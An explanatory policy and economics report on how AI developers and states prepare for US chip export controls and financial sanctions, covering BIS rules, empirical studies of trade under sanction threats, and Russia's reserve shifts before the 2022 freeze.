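# How AI developers and states prepare their compute supply and financing before export controls take effect

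## What an export control is and what can be done before it binds

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, companies or uses. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, chiefly to limit what Chinese companies can obtain. There is usually some warning, such as a newspaper report of a draft rule, a threat from an official or a bill moving through Congress. In the weeks or years before the licence requirement takes effect, those who expect to lose access can buy, move, borrow or look for another supplier. States and banks did much the same before older trade and financial sanctions. Which preparations are useful depends on where in the supply chain the control falls and how much warning there is.

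### How a chip reaches an AI developer

The processors at issue are accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, H20 and H200, which are used to train and run AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) traces an accelerator's path from specification to data centre. A company, most often Nvidia, designs the chip with specialist software. A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC of Taiwan. Memory makers supply stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor. A packaging plant joins the processor and memory into one unit, and a testing company checks it.

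Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Hewlett Packard then build the units into racks with thousands of cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this stage as much harder to trace than the others because it is spread over Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico. A cloud company or data centre operator installs the racks. The AI developer comes last and may never own a chip. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia lists server makers, integrators and distributors among its direct customers, and describes AI model makers as using its hardware at cloud providers.

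Some of these stages have very few suppliers. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by a stage's score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce that score. Cloud computing scores 1,410, or about seven equal firms. HBM, with three makers, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, where one firm does close to 90 per cent of the work, scores 8,100, and the machines that print leading-edge circuits score 10,000 because a single company makes them. Akimitsu argues that when an input has so few suppliers, the greater threat to buyers is losing it rather than paying more for it, since each input is a small part of the final cost. Buyers can budget for a higher price, but they need stock or a second source to prepare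 for a cut-off.

### Where a government can demand a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. It can require a licence for the machines a foundry buys, for HBM, and for finished chips and the servers that contain them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists other transactions that BIS began to control, or controlled more tightly, with its November 2026 rule on remote access, meaning the use of chips in another company's data centre over a network. These include deliveries to data centres that serve Chinese companies above a set amount, deliveries to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and a foundry or packager's handover of certain chips whose designer BIS has not cleared.

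Much of this chain lies outside the United States, and an accelerator made in Taiwan can reach a Chinese customer without entering the country. The foreign direct product rule therefore extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* widened the rule's use in December 2024.

A control can also depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS often refuses. In September 2025 BIS extended this requirement to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations, then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (BIS, 2025). According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), advanced chips have also needed a licence since 17 November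 2023 when they are for a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever that company is located.

BIS uses total processing performance (TPP) to decide which chips need a licence. TPP is essentially the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. A chip that runs twice as fast on numbers half as long therefore gets the same TPP. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. This agrees with a TechCrunch estimate, cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

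A change in how BIS reviews licence applications can matter as much to a buyer as a new rule, because it affects the chance of getting a licence. Under a presumption of denial, BIS starts from refusal, while under case-by-case review it weighs each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, including the H200, from presumed denial to case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not wait longer as a result and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US users. Shipments to China from third countries stayed under the presumption of denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies apply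 more readily when refusal is not the starting point.

BIS can also act without a public rule, by telling a company that it needs a licence. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier US limits on sales to China. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reported that Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, after the government told it that H20 exports to China would need a licence.

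### From first rumour to enforcement

"Before the control" can mean before any of five events. A rumour is an unofficial report that officials are considering a measure. A public threat comes from someone who can impose the measure or help impose it. Officials publish the text when they announce the measure, and the text becomes binding when it enters into force. Enforcement begins when officials act against breaches, which may happen later or never.

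The gap between announcement and entry into force is often short. BIS published *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on 25 October 2023, and the headquarters test took effect 23 days later. The H200 policy of January 2026, which loosened a control, took effect on the day of publication. The law on which BIS relied, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, also allows it to tighten controls without a prior proposal, public comment or delay. A buyer who waits for the official text may therefore have only days to prepare, or no time at all. Anyone who prepares on a larger scale has to act on a rumour or a threat and accept the risk of being wrong.

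The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 showed that this risk is real. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. According to a Hogan Lovells note on JD Supra, the rule took effect on 13 January 2025, companies were to comply from 15 May, and some security duties would start only in January 2026. On 13 May, two days before compliance was due, the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Companies had had four months to prepare for requirements that never bound them. The text stayed in the regulations until its formal repeal in November 2026.

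In between, exporters could not easily tell what still applied. The Diffusion Rule had absorbed part of the older headquarters test, so some asked whether BIS had stopped enforcing that test as well. In May 2026 BIS answered that it had not. For a year, at least some of the companies concerned had been unsure whether the test was being enforced, even though it was in force. A purchase from that period may therefore reflect a belief that the test was not being enforced rather than an expectation of a new rule.

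### Four kinds of preparation, and where evasion begins

The simplest response is to buy early. A company that expects a restriction brings purchases forward, so it holds more by a given date than it otherwise would. But the licence requirement applies to the shipment, so a contract signed before the deadline helps little if the goods leave after it. A savings clause may let certain shipments finish under the old rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 clause allowed 30 days for qualifying goods already on their way. Falsifying a shipping date is evasion, and so is sending chips after the deadline through a trader who hides their destination.

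Chips that arrived lawfully have generally remained usable. In May 2026, BIS told genuine data centre operators that its guidance did not oblige them to stop using the chips they already had, though only "until further notice". That protection has since narrowed. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that installed chips can now require a licence if the operator changes who uses them.

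A buyer can also change suppliers, by adapting its software to another company's accelerators or approving a second source of memory. This takes longer than placing an order, and buying from a non-American firm may not avoid the controls, because the foreign direct product rule can also cover that firm's goods. A restricted company that has a front company pose as the designer and place its order with a foundry is concealing the customer rather than changing suppliers.

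Other companies change their location or legal form. They build data centres abroad, move their headquarters, or sell a stake so that ownership falls below a threshold. These changes affect whether a control applies only if they are real and alter a fact that the rule tests. Since November 2023, for example, buying through a Singapore subsidiary has not exempted a Chinese company from the chip licence requirement, because the requirement depends on the buyer's ultimate parent. A genuine sale of the subsidiary to new owners could remove the requirement. Transferring the shares to nominees who hold them for the old owner would not, and using nominees to obtain chips without a licence is evasion.

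The remaining kind of preparation is financial. A developer can raise money before foreign investors are barred from providing it, or pay deposits to secure capacity. A state can move its reserves (the foreign currency assets and gold of its central bank) out of a likely opponent's reach. These steps are lawful while no restriction applies, but hiding a barred investor behind an intermediary fund once the bar is in force is a breach.

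The line is less clear when companies rent compute abroad. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In November 2026 it took the position that its 2023 rule had already covered chips sent to third countries for rental to Chinese companies, a reading that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. A Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia in 2024 was lawfully using a gap under the earlier advice, but its supplier may have been in breach under the later reading. Calling every such arrangement evasion would retroactively apply the 2026 position to people who had official advice to the contrary. The word fits better where someone hid a customer or a destination.

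### Telling anticipation from growth

Demand for accelerators has grown so fast that a jump in Chinese purchases before a control is weak evidence by itself that buyers bought more because they expected the control. To attribute part of the jump to that expectation, a researcher has to estimate what buyers would have done without the threat.

One way to estimate early buying is to compare the threatened buyers with similar buyers whom the control will not cover, and subtract the second group's growth in purchases from the first's. This removes the effect of anything that changed both groups' purchases equally, such as a new model generation or a fall in prices. In the chip market, however, the method can overstate early buying because supply is tight. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese buyers and buyers elsewhere each took 100,000 accelerators last year and would each have taken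 165,000 this year, but fear of a control leads the Chinese buyers to take 15,000 more. If factories are already at full output, those chips come out of deliveries to everyone else, and the totals become 180,000 and 150,000. The comparison then gives 30,000 chips of early buying, twice the true number. The method errs in the opposite direction if some buyers elsewhere are stocking data centres for Chinese customers, because their early purchases count as growth in the comparison group.

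Timing helps distinguish buying ahead of a control from ordinary growth, which would not be expected to speed up in the week a draft leaks. Researchers should measure from the first rumour, because measuring from the announcement counts early buying as normal demand. But rumours circulate privately before anyone publishes them, and deliveries can come months after orders. Rising purchases can also prompt officials to threaten a control, rather than the reverse.

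In other settings, an analyst would look for evidence of stockpiling in a later slump in sales, as buyers use up their stocks. An export control reduces sales once it binds, whether or not buyers stocked up, so a slump is evidence of stockpiling mainly when the control is postponed or dropped. The end of the Diffusion Rule is one such case, though an imperfect one because BIS announced other chip measures on the same day.

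A company's purchases can also be compared with its needs. Dividing its stock by its monthly use gives its months of cover, which is how long it could operate without new deliveries. A sudden rise suggests that the company is buying for something other than current production, but the reason might be a tariff, a general shortage or an expansion planned for next year rather than an expected export control. Stock figures are also hard to obtain, and sales records often name a server maker or distributor instead of the company that will use the chip.

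Documents and testimony are the most direct evidence of motive. A contract that provides for an expected licence requirement, or a procurement manager's testimony about instructions to buy before a deadline, can establish that a company acted in expectation of controls, but not how much it would have bought anyway. The speaker's interests can also bias such evidence. A chip seller that opposes controls has reason to stress the harm they do, and a buyer may exaggerate its stocks to calm investors. Company accounts are more reliable on amounts but can leave the motive open. Nvidia's $4.5 billion H20 charge is solid evidence that the notice was costly to the seller, but it is equally consistent with a company caught by surprise and with one that had built up supply for customers who were hurrying to buy.

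## What trade does when sanctions are threatened: evidence from 1950 to 2023

Chip controls are few and recent, so it is hard to separate their effect on buying from other changes in the market. Economists who study trade sanctions have many more cases to compare, as well as Russian customs records detailed enough to follow one product from one country month by month. In data on many countries over several decades, trade between two countries tends to rise when one threatens the other with sanctions, but in the Russian data, trade in goods at risk of sanctions fell, sometimes more than a year before the ban.

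### Threats in the long-run data

*The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2016) compared threatened with imposed sanctions between 1960 and 2009. Threats increased trade between the sanctioning country and its target, while imposed sanctions reduced it, including trade in food and medical supplies. Afesorgbor suggests that firms on both sides stockpile before sanctions take effect. This is plausible, but trade figures only record goods crossing a border, not whether firms stored them.

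These results come from a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the cost of trading between them. Large neighbours trade more than small, distant countries, much as gravity depends on mass and distance. A researcher fits the model to many pairs of countries, then checks whether trade is above or below the prediction in years with a threat. In simplified form, the version in Allen (2019), in *Winning the War*, a doctoral dissertation, is:

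ln E(i,j,t) = a(i,j) + a(i,t) + a(j,t) + b × T(i,j,t) + other terms + error

E is the value of exports from country i to country j in year t, and T equals 1 in a year with a threat and 0 otherwise. The term a(i,j) absorbs factors that stay constant for that pair of countries, such as distance or a common language. The terms a(i,t) and a(j,t) absorb factors that affect all of one country's trade in a given year, such as a recession. The coefficient b measures the difference in exports that remains in threat years. Because exports are in logarithms, b corresponds to a change of 100 × (e^b − 1) per cent.

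Allen applied the model to 180 countries between 1950 and 2005. When the exporting country threatened sanctions, its sales to the target were about 43 per cent higher than the model otherwise predicts (b = 0.359, standard error 0.119), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 13 to 81 per cent. Threats by the importing country had no significant effect. Allen interprets the difference as evidence of stockpiling, since a buyer has more reason to hurry when the supplier may stop selling. The result for exporter threats is the relevant one for chip controls, which the exporter also threatens.

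The 43 per cent figure warrants caution because the indicator T covers threats of any kind of economic sanction, including travel bans and cuts in foreign aid, which need not restrict trade. Allen's list of imposed sanctions includes 58 export restrictions, 447 import restrictions and 191 reductions in aid. This mix may explain why sanctions imposed by the exporter had no significant effect on its sales, while those imposed by the importer cut trade by about half. It also means the average threat in the data may have had little in common with a threat to withhold an essential input.

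Zero has no logarithm, so Allen replaces zero trade with one dollar. A pair of countries that goes from no trade to $1 million then registers an increase of 13.8 log points, nearly 40 times the estimated effect of a threat, so a few pairs that start or stop trading can strongly influence the average. The model also does not rule out that governments issue threats when trade with a particular partner is already growing, perhaps because growing trade gives them more to threaten with.

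### Turning to third countries before sanctions begin

A threatened country can also look for other suppliers and customers. Allen mentions that Nicaragua's Sandinista government redirected its trade in the 1980s to soften the effect of sanctions it expected. To see how common this is, he identified each target's ten largest suppliers and ten largest customers in the year before the episode, leaving out any that joined the sanctions. During threats, purchases from these suppliers were about 42 per cent higher and sales to these customers about 43 per cent higher. Once sanctions were in force, the figures were 55 and 50 per cent, so on these estimates most of the diversion happened before sanctions took effect.

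That conclusion is less certain than the 42 per cent figure makes it seem. The model controls for the target's total imports in each year, so the 42 per cent is a gain relative to the target's smaller suppliers and does not show that total purchases from third countries rose. Part of the gain could also come from how Allen chose the ten suppliers. A country that has just ranked among the top ten is probably selling more to the target than it has on average since 1950, and would probably have kept doing so for a few years without any threat. Because the model compares each pair of countries with its own average, it would count some of these higher sales as diversion.

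The result also weakens when Allen separates threats by severity. Threats of blockades and embargoes are still associated with large increases in direct trade between the two countries, but the estimates for third countries are no longer statistically significant, and he concludes that this version gives no strong evidence of diversion during threats. There are few blockades and embargoes in the data, so this may reflect a shortage of cases rather than an absence of diversion.

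Researchers disagree about whether sanctions divert trade to third countries even after they take effect, when the data are better. *The Impact of US Trade Sanctions* covers 79 countries from 1980 to 2020 and finds that partial and complete US sanctions reduced the target's trade with third countries as well as with the United States. Jena, Akash and Gupta (2023) describe the literature on diversion as inconclusive. Allen's result for threats is therefore best treated as a reason to look for early diversion in particular cases, such as Russia, where customs records allow a closer look.

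### Russian imports after February 2022

*Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, September 2025) examines how Russian imports responded to sanctions that firms could anticipate. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the sanctioning governments announced that more measures would follow if the war continued, but did not say which goods they would cover. These sanctions restricted the sanctioning countries' exports, so they are closer to chip controls than most of the sanctions in Allen's data.

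The customs records give each shipment's ten-digit product code, the country that sent the goods and the country that made them. Egorov and colleagues matched these records with the sanctions of nine authorities: the United States, the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They then followed trade flows, each of them one product from one country, such as a particular type of pump from Germany. By the end of 2023, about 72,000 flows had come under sanctions.

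Egorov and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group of trade flows with the change in another when flows come under sanctions in different months. Researchers commonly use the period just before a measure as the baseline, which would hide any anticipation. Egorov and colleagues instead compared each flow with its own level before the invasion. They also controlled for three sources of variation: lasting differences between flows, monthly changes that affected a product from every country, and monthly changes that affected every product from a country. The last covers events such as the closure of EU airspace or a consumer boycott, to the extent that they affected all of a country's products equally.

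Trade data show no sign of preparation for most of the sanctions. Of the sanctioned flows, 86.6 per cent came under sanctions in March and April 2022, and these did not move unusually between January 2021 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Governments had threatened sanctions during those months, and Russia's central bank had been moving reserves out of dollars for years. Egorov and colleagues suggest that firms may not have adjusted because they knew too little about which measures were likely. However, their method removes any change that affected all of a country's goods equally, so it could have missed a general rush to import from the West.

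The pattern was different for trade flows sanctioned after April 2022. They were a small minority by number but made up about 21 per cent of sanctioned trade by value. In the months before their own sanctions took effect, they were on average 34 per cent below the level implied by comparison with other flows, and afterwards they were 47 per cent below it. In log points, about two-thirds of the eventual decline therefore happened while the trade was still legal. Trade in goods that governments banned in 2023 had often begun to fall as soon as the war started.

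Firms could make a good guess at which products would be banned next, because the nine authorities sanctioned many of the same products at different times. Suppliers in Germany or Japan could treat a US ban on their product as a warning. But the lists overlapped only partly, and many suppliers who might reasonably have expected a ban never faced one. Egorov and colleagues found that when a product was first banned in March 2022, trade in it from the sanctioning countries that never banned it fell by 34 per cent on average. For products first banned in April, the decline lasted only about three months, and for products first banned later, it averaged 20 per cent.

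To estimate the total, Egorov and colleagues calculated what Russia would have imported without each effect. The figures below cover March 2022 to December 2023. The second column excludes months in which a flow was zero, so it includes reductions in continuing trade but not trade that stopped altogether.

| Source of the change in Russian imports | All flows, $ billion | Non-zero flows only, $ billion |
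|---|---:|---:|
| Decline before sanctions took effect | −2.74 | −2.49 |
| Sanctions in force | −10.96 | −4.01 |
| Change in rerouted trade before the first sanctions | −0.30 | −0.44 |
| Change in rerouted trade afterwards | −1.38 | −0.38 |
| Threatened flows that never came under sanctions | −23.94 | −14.56 |
| All effects combined | −35.96 | −21.87 |

The loss of almost $36 billion equals about a month and a half of Russia's imports in 2021. Two-thirds of it came from trade flows that were threatened with sanctions but never sanctioned. Each of these flows lost less than a sanctioned one, but together they were worth far more than the sanctioned flows. The estimate covers only the losses added by the later escalation and the expectation of it. It leaves out the direct effect of the sanctions of March and April 2022, so it does not show that threats did more damage than sanctions over the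 whole war.

The size of the loss depends a good deal on the measure. Without the zeros, it falls to about $22 billion, though the share from threatened flows hardly changes. By weight, the combined loss was 1.8 billion kilograms, or about nine days of imports at the 2021 rate. Egorov and colleagues note that sanctioned products are worth more per kilogram than most imports, which explains some of the gap. The evidence that many threatened flows shrank is stronger than the evidence for the headline total.

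Trade could also have fallen before the sanctions without anyone anticipating them, if governments banned goods after their own exporters had stopped selling them, when a ban would cost little. Egorov and colleagues have to assume that this did not happen in general, and they acknowledge that firms may have lobbied to delay bans on goods for which Russia was an important market. Such timing cannot explain why flows that no government banned also fell. Those flows could have fallen because companies withdrew voluntarily from the same products, for example if machinery makers left Russia to protect their reputation while food companies stayed. The method removes the effect of boycotts on a country's exports as a whole, but not of boycotts limited to one industry.

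The same records give some evidence of buying through other countries. Egorov and colleagues looked at Armenia, China, Georgia, Hong Kong, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Before any authority had sanctioned a product, shipments of it from these countries had risen by 0.26 log points. The paper reports this as 23 per cent, but an increase of 0.26 log points is about 30 per cent. Data on the country of manufacture show that the additional goods were made elsewhere, mainly in the sanctioning countries, and were not local substitutes. This is better evidence of early stocking through third countries than Allen's, because it shows the route of the goods. It is still fragile, because most of the rerouting estimates were no longer significant when Egorov and colleagues estimated all the effects together using a cleaner comparison group.

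### Hurrying buyers and withdrawing sellers

Buyers and sellers can respond to a threat of sanctions in opposite ways. A buyer who may lose a supplier wants the goods now. The supplier has to decide whether to commit more credit, spare parts and service staff to a customer it may soon lose, and it may fear that a ban will arrive while goods are in transit or a bill is unpaid. Trade figures show the net result. In the long-run data, buyers' rush to purchase seems to outweigh sellers' caution, but the reverse seems to have happened in Russia after the invasion. Egorov and colleagues say the mechanism remains unclear, but the pattern is consistent with exporters gradually winding down their business.

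The kind of threat may explain this. Many of the older threats came from one government seeking a concession, and sellers could reasonably expect trade to survive the dispute. After February 2022, Russia was at war and already under heavy sanctions, and several governments had promised more, so sellers had little to gain by protecting their relationships with Russian buyers. Those buyers presumably had strong reasons to hurry, but they could not buy from companies that no longer wanted to sell to them.

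Some of the contrast may come from the methods. Allen looks at all trade between two countries in a year, while Egorov and colleagues look at one product relative to others from the same country. If a threat caused a country's food exports to the target to rise by $30 million and its machinery exports to fall by $10 million, Allen's data would show a $20 million increase. Egorov and colleagues' method would subtract the change common to both products and show machinery exports falling relative to food exports. Both results would be correct. Annual figures also can't separate the effect of a threat in March from that of a ban in September of the same year.

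The first step towards explaining the difference in results would be to apply the method used for Russia, with monthly data on individual products, to threats made before 2022. If trade in the threatened products rose in those cases, the difference would be due to the threats themselves and the war. If it fell, the difference would be due mostly to the methods.

Prices would help to identify whether buyers or sellers caused a fall in trade. Volumes fall in either case, but prices rise if sellers withdraw while buyers still want the goods, and fall if buyers leave first. The Russian customs records include unit values, so this test is possible, although a shift towards more expensive models within a product code could look like a price rise. Order books would be better evidence because they show what buyers wanted and which side cancelled orders.

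If purchases fell after a threat of sanctions lapsed, that would suggest stockpiling. Inventory figures would be more direct evidence, but neither Allen's trade data nor the Russian customs records include them.

### Goods with few sellers and long queues

Accelerators differ from most of the goods in these studies in ways that affect both sides. For the buyer, hurrying works only if the warning is longer than the wait for delivery. Companies had 23 days' notice of the headquarters test in 2023, so a buyer who placed a new order on the first day and faced a six-month queue would have received nothing in time. When factories are at full output, a threatened buyer can get chips sooner only by taking someone else's place in the queue, perhaps by paying a higher price or a larger deposit. The reaction that Allen finds in shipments would therefore appear first in orders, deposits and resale prices,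 and shipments might not change at all.

A company that sells machinery to Russia may have to find new customers before it can afford to leave, whereas a chip company with a queue can sell a cancelled order to the next buyer. Withdrawing therefore costs the chip company little, but it also has much less reason to withdraw early, because it can keep selling until the control takes effect and then redirect the remaining orders. Products made for the threatened market, such as Nvidia's H20, are harder to sell elsewhere, so a cautious seller would have cut production as the risk grew. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge suggests that it did not cut production, or did not cut it enough, which is the opposite of the Russian pattern.

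The chip market has so few sellers that an average of thousands of separate decisions, as in the Russian data, is also a poor guide to it. One exporter's misjudgement barely changes that average, but Nvidia's decision about how to allocate its output could determine whether the chip trade as a whole rises or falls when controls are threatened.

Allen's evidence on alternative suppliers applies least to chips. His typical target could turn to ten large trading partners, whereas only one or two firms can carry out some stages of chip production, and the foreign direct product rule can also cover the goods of non-American firms. The rerouting in the Russian records is a closer parallel, because those buyers obtained goods made in the sanctioning countries through another country, and a buyer of Nvidia chips could try the same. However, BIS considers the buyer's ultimate parent as well as the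 destination, so a shipment through a third country may already need a licence before any new control takes effect.

The large effect on goods that never came under sanctions is harder to apply to chips. The nearest equivalents would be chips just below a performance threshold, or sales to countries that might be added to a rule later. A seller who feared wider controls might hold back on these too, as exporters to Russia appear to have done. But a buyer who expects to lose access to the best chips has a reason to want more of the permitted ones, and a chipmaker with no other use for those has a reason to supply them. Researchers also could not measure the effect as Egorov and colleagues did. That method requires several countries to export the same product and only some of them to have banned its export, but nearly all of the most advanced chips come from a single foundry in Taiwan.

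## How states moved reserves and debt before financial sanctions, 2014 to 2026

A central bank that expects a freeze on its assets has more control than a buyer of goods that expects sanctions. The buyer needs a seller willing to deliver quickly, while the central bank can sell foreign bonds and buy gold on open markets without the consent of the government that might impose the freeze. Most of a central bank's reserves are claims abroad, such as foreign government bonds and deposits at foreign banks. In a freeze, a government forbids the institutions under its authority to carry out the owner's instructions, so the owner keeps its title to the assets but cannot spend them. Russia had eight years between its annexation of Crimea and its full-scale invasion of Ukraine to move its reserves out of reach, but it still lost the use of about half of them.

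### Russia's reserves from 2014 to 2022

The United States and the EU imposed trade and financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, after it annexed Crimea. Russia's central bank then began to buy gold faster, according to *Gold as International Reserves* (Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell, 2023). In 2021 the bank confirmed that all its gold was in vaults in Russia. It had acquired nearly 2,000 tonnes, according to *De-Dollarization?* (Weiss, 2025), a Federal Reserve discussion paper.

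Fear of sanctions after 2014 cannot explain all of this. Russia had been adding gold since 2007, and Weiss cites evidence that it significantly cut the dollar's share of its reserves in 2006. Russia also mines a lot of gold, and central banks in gold-producing countries tend to hold more of it.

Russia made the largest known shift of reserves away from the United States in 2018, after a major round of US financial sanctions. It cut the share of its reserves held at US institutions from around 30 per cent to about 5 per cent, according to the political scientist Daniel McDowell in OMFIF's *Geoeconomics will loom large in reserve manager decisions* (2023). The drop could reflect both sales of US Treasury bonds and transfers of dollar assets to institutions elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two, because US authorities keep each country's official purchases and sales confidential.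 BOFIT (2022), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Russia converted a substantial amount of dollar assets into yuan in 2018. By June 2021, Russia held about a quarter of all central banks' yuan assets.

The table shows what the reserves consisted of in the last two years before the invasion, as a percentage of market value. The first two columns come from the Bank of Russia (2022) and the third from Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*.

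| Asset | June 2020 | June 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Euro | 29.5 | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| Gold | 22.9 | 21.7 | 21.5 |
| US dollar | 22.2 | 16.4 | 10.9 |
| Yuan | 12.2 | 13.1 | 17.1 |
| Sterling and other currencies | 13.1 | 16.5 | 16.6 |

During 2021 the dollar's share fell by 10.3 percentage points, while the euro's rose by 4.7 and the yuan's by 4.3. Exchange rates explain part of these changes, but the shares had been moving in the same directions for years. Interest does not explain the preference for euros, because in the year to June 2021 the central bank lost 0.54 per cent on its euro assets, measured in euros, but earned 0.12 per cent on its dollar assets and 2.24 per cent on its yuan assets. These figures fit a political motive for leaving the dollar better than a search for income.

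Russia's central bank also had ordinary reasons to keep large reserves in Western currencies. Its rules required issuers and counterparties to have a credit rating of at least A. It also had to hold more liquid assets in each currency than it owed in that currency. It owed dollars, euros, sterling, yen and yuan, mainly to the National Wealth Fund, where the government saves oil and gas revenue. The French and German governments easily met the rating requirement, but a credit rating measures the risk that a borrower cannot pay, not the risk that it will refuse to let Russia use the money.

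### Why the freeze still reached about half

Russia had reserves of $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022, according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022). It invaded Ukraine six days later, and the United States, the EU, the UK and others prohibited transactions with Russia's central bank. MoneyCentral estimated that up to half of the reserves, or about $300 billion, were frozen.

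The frozen share was so large because much of Russia's reserves consisted of claims on countries that joined the United States in the freeze. The Bank of Russia's accounts break down its June 2021 assets by the country of the issuer or the bank that owed the money. Only 6.6 per cent were claims on the United States, but 12.2 per cent were claims on France, 10.0 per cent on Japan and 9.5 per cent on Germany. With the UK, Austria and Canada included, the total for countries that took part in the freeze was 48.6 per cent. If these shares still applied in February 2022, that was about $313 billion, close to the reported amount frozen.

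Russia had prepared mainly for the United States to act alone. Most of its remaining dollar reserves were already claims on issuers and banks outside the United States, so Washington could not freeze them simply by ordering an American bank to do so. But nearly half of the reserve share that the dollar lost in 2021 went to the euro, and the EU froze Russia's euro reserves too. The euro's share had reached a record high at the start of 2022 (BOFIT, 2022).

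Russia could have foreseen a freeze, since US sanctions had already cut off the central banks of Libya, Venezuela and Iran from their dollar reserves, but a joint freeze this large was much harder to foresee. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026) cite a database of 117 freezes and seizures of central bank assets since 1914. As a share of world reserves, the amount frozen in Russia's case was more than three times that of the median country in the database. Russian officials may have thought that Europe would not join a freeze, or that the amount was too large to freeze.

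Russia's gold and yuan, worth about $138 billion and $110 billion at their January shares of reserves, limited the loss. If Russia had held that money in Western currencies, the freeze could have reached most of its reserves. Central bank governor Elvira Nabiullina told parliament in April 2022 that the country had enough gold and yuan, but neither was as useful as the euros it had lost. Yuan can pay for imports from China but are not fully convertible into other currencies. Foreign courts cannot seize gold held in Moscow, but banks that lend against gold or swap it for currency expect it to be held at the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York or another recognised vault. A central bank that brings its gold home therefore loses some ways to raise money with it.

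According to McDowell, China has probably moved some of its US Treasury bonds to custodians in places such as Belgium. This may protect the bonds from sanctions imposed by the United States alone, but it would not have protected Russia's reserves in 2022, because the EU, which includes Belgium, froze them too.

Russia's published accounts no longer show its preparations. In March 2022 the Bank of Russia suspended its reports on the composition of its reserves to reduce the risk from sanctions, according to its *Disclosure of Russia's international reserves* (2022).

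### Borrowing before sanctions

A state can also prepare by borrowing less abroad, selling more of its bonds to domestic banks and pension funds, and reducing the share of its bonds in foreign hands. Unlike a freeze on reserves, sanctions on borrowing leave a government with the money it has already borrowed. But they can stop it from replacing old loans as these fall due, and foreign holders may sell its bonds all at once. A government that borrows for ten years before a ban can keep the money for that long, instead of having to find new lenders within months as it would with six-month loans.

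The evidence on debt is much thinner than on reserves. None of the cross-country studies below isolates borrowing in anticipation of sanctions. Arslanalp and colleagues include public debt only as a control variable in explaining gold holdings. Russia is also a poor test case, because US and EU financial sanctions were in force from 2014. A later fall in its foreign borrowing could mean that the government chose to borrow less, that lenders refused, or that sanctions had closed the market.

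The share of bonds held by foreigners is just as ambiguous, because it falls both when a government turns to domestic buyers and when nervous foreigners sell. Bond prices would help separate the two, since they should hold up if the government is selling less to willing foreign investors and fall if foreigners are selling out of fear. A convincing study would also need the dates of the first sanctions threats, the terms of each new bond, and data on similar borrowers that had not been threatened.

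Argentina moved reserves to protect them from creditors rather than sanctions. It defaulted on its debt in 2001 and by 2003 had moved assets out of the United States, including from the New York Fed, so that creditors could not seize them through the courts. Its central bank bought gold in 2004, and the government restructured the debt in 2005. Decisions about reserves and debt were hard to separate because the unpaid debt put the reserves at risk.

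Reserves and debt were also linked in Russia, though less obviously. When the oil price was above a set level, the government saved the extra tax revenue and converted it into foreign currency. This reduced its need to borrow but added to the assets that other countries could freeze. Bindseil and colleagues measure a country's exposure by its net international investment position, which is what its residents own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners. A country that has paid off its foreign debts and saved abroad has fewer payments it can withhold in response to a freeze than one that owes roughly as much as it owns.

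### Gold purchases by sanctioned and threatened states

Most of the cross-country research concerns gold, because a central bank can keep it at home and doesn't rely on anyone abroad to honour it. Arslanalp and colleagues identified 14 countries that bought gold over two decades and raised its share of their reserves by at least 5 percentage points. All were emerging markets, including Russia, Türkiye, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

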